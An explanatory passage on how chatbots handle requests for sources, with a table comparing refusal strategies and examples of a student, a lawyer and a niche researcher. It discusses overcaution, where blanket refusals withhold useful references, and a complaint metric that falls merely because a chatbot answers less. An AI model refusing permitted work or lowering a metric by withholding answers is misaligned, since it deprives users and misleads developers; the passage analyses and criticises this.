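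The cost of declining depends on which requests the chatbot turns down. Suppose that 100 people ask for a source and that the chatbot, if it always answered from memory, would give 50 real references and 50 false ones. It now declines half of the requests, and users catch 90% of the false references they still receive:

| | Real references | False references | Complaints about false references |
|---|---|---|---|
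| Never declines | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Declines half at random | 25 | 25 | 22.5 |
| Declines half, mostly where recall is weak | 40 | 10 | 9 |

Complaints about false references fall when a chatbot gives better references, but also when it just gives fewer. A chatbot that declines at random withholds one real reference for every false one, and the references it still gives are no more reliable than before. A developer who tracks only these complaints would count either change as progress. The developer could tell the two apart by counting the requests that end with a real and relevant source.

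Whether an uncertain reference is worth offering also depends on what the user does with it. A student who looks up every title may lose a few minutes on a false reference and save an hour with a real one. Even if 90% of the references are false, the student saves time overall if a real one saves more than nine times as long as a false one takes to check. A lawyer who files references without checking them can lose far more from one false case than they would gain from a real one. A chatbot often can't distinguish between these users, so refusing to offer any uncertain references protects the lawyer but deprives the student of useful ones.

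Refusals also affect people with unusual questions the most. A model that declines when its recall is weak will decline more often for a researcher studying rural school dropout than for one studying climate change, and the first researcher probably has fewer other places to look. Searching would serve both of them better than declining. A chatbot without search can still suggest databases, search terms or researchers who may have worked on the subject, if it makes clear that it hasn't confirmed them.
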